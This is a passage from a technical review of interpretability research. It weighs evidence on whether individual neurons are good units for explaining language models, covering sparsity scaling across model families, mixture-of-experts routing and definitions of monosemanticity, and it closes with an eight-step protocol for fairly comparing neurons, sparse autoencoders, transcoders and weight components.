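In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by their activating passages, descriptions and effects, without training anything. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. As with SAEs, the detection results depend on the method used for comparison, so a neuron is a good choice if there are no labels but probably a poor one if there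 are many.

### Objections to the neuron results

The sparsity result came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. This number rose with model size in all four families of ordinary (dense) models.

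| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share of active neurons means that larger models are sparser relative to their size. But the number of active neurons matters more to a person or an AI agent who wants to explain a prediction, and 286,000 are far too many to read. Part of the increase in this number may come from the test itself. Larger models have a lower loss, and each further reduction takes more compute, so staying within 2.9% is probably a stricter requirement for them.

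The figure for Tigges and colleagues' model also depends on which neurons are counted. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, which their test left untouched. In the experts chosen by the router, the test kept 320 of 4,096 neurons, or 7.8%. When the shared expert is counted too, inneratom-ai finds that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same loss.

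The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons responded to unusually few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token.

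All these results also depend on the test text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help with behavior nobody has anticipated, and suggests testing it on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, unusual tokens that confuse the model, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. The post also proposes, as a simple baseline, that an explanation of the model's behavior should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt.

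Older evidence against neurons still counts, but it may not apply to current models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that neurons were less complete and less interpretable than principal components in AlexNet, an early image model. Cammarata attributes similar problems in InceptionV1, another early image model, to its architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements.

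Weight components offer an independent check on whether neurons are the right units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that parameter decomposition finds fewer live MLP components than there are neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues' model has 12,288 MLP neurons, but the 24 matrices they decomposed, including those for attention, have only 9,972 live components in total. If the MLPs computed many more features than they have neurons, one would expect more components. But the decomposition loses some of the model's performance and seems to merge some unrelated computations, so the true number could be higher.

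Some of the disagreement arises because people use "monosemantic" in different senses. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several criteria in use, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description, playing a single causal role and not being divisible into smaller components. A unit can meet some of these criteria but not others. The "John" neuron, for example, seems to play a single causal role but fire on inputs that don't form a coherent set. Critics who measure neurons' activations and advocates who measure their effects can therefore both be right.

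### A protocol for comparing methods

No published study has yet evaluated all four kinds of component on the same full set of tests. The protocol below would make such a comparison reasonably fair.

1. **Fix the model, the site and the data.** Use the same MLPs for every method, including one early and one late layer, because neuron features are rare in early layers. Train all the learned decompositions on the same text. Test them on new text of the same kind and, separately, on unusual text such as jailbreaks and gibberish.

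2. **Write down what each component reads, writes and leaves behind.** Split neurons and weight components by sign. Say whether the value of a weight component is its activation or its importance. Use mean ablation for every method, and include any reconstruction error or remainder that stays in the model.

3. **Give every method the same help.** If the neurons get a trained linear correction, the SAEs and transcoders should get one too. Train transcoders both on each layer's output and on the model's final output. Try at least two ways of choosing components, since the switch to RelP changed how neurons compared with SAEs.

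4. **Plot curves over several budgets.** Measure the loss increase and the KL divergence with, for example, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 active components per MLP output, and report the other two counts of sparsity as well. Probing needs several values of k and steering needs several strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, so a result at one strength may say little about the others.

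5. **Include random, neuron and supervised baselines.** A dictionary with random directions shows how much of a score comes without learning. The strongest neurons, at the same budget, show what training a dictionary adds. For probing, the supervised baseline is an ordinary probe on the whole activation vector. For steering, it should include difference-in-means and prompting. Wu and Arora (2025) plot detection against steering for such methods, which makes it easy to see that some are good at only one of the two.

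6. **Make the tests hard enough.** Use near misses as controls for descriptions, and sample activations from the whole range. After probing, check that the chosen component's strongest activations in ordinary text really contain the concept. Run the adversarial ablation with the same number of steps for every method.

7. **Train several seeds.** Three is a minimum for SAEs, transcoders and weight components, and more is better when the methods score similarly. Report what share of the components reappears across runs. A given model's neurons don't change between runs, so repeat only the evaluation for them, and use several models to see whether the result is general.

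8. **Report a profile of scores with error bars.** Give separate results for faithfulness, description, concept detection, steering, atomicity and completeness, since any weights for an overall score would be arbitrary. The error bars should include both the variation between training runs and the noise of the evaluation, which for some metrics is as large as the gains that papers report. Where two methods' error bars overlap at every budget, call the result a tie.
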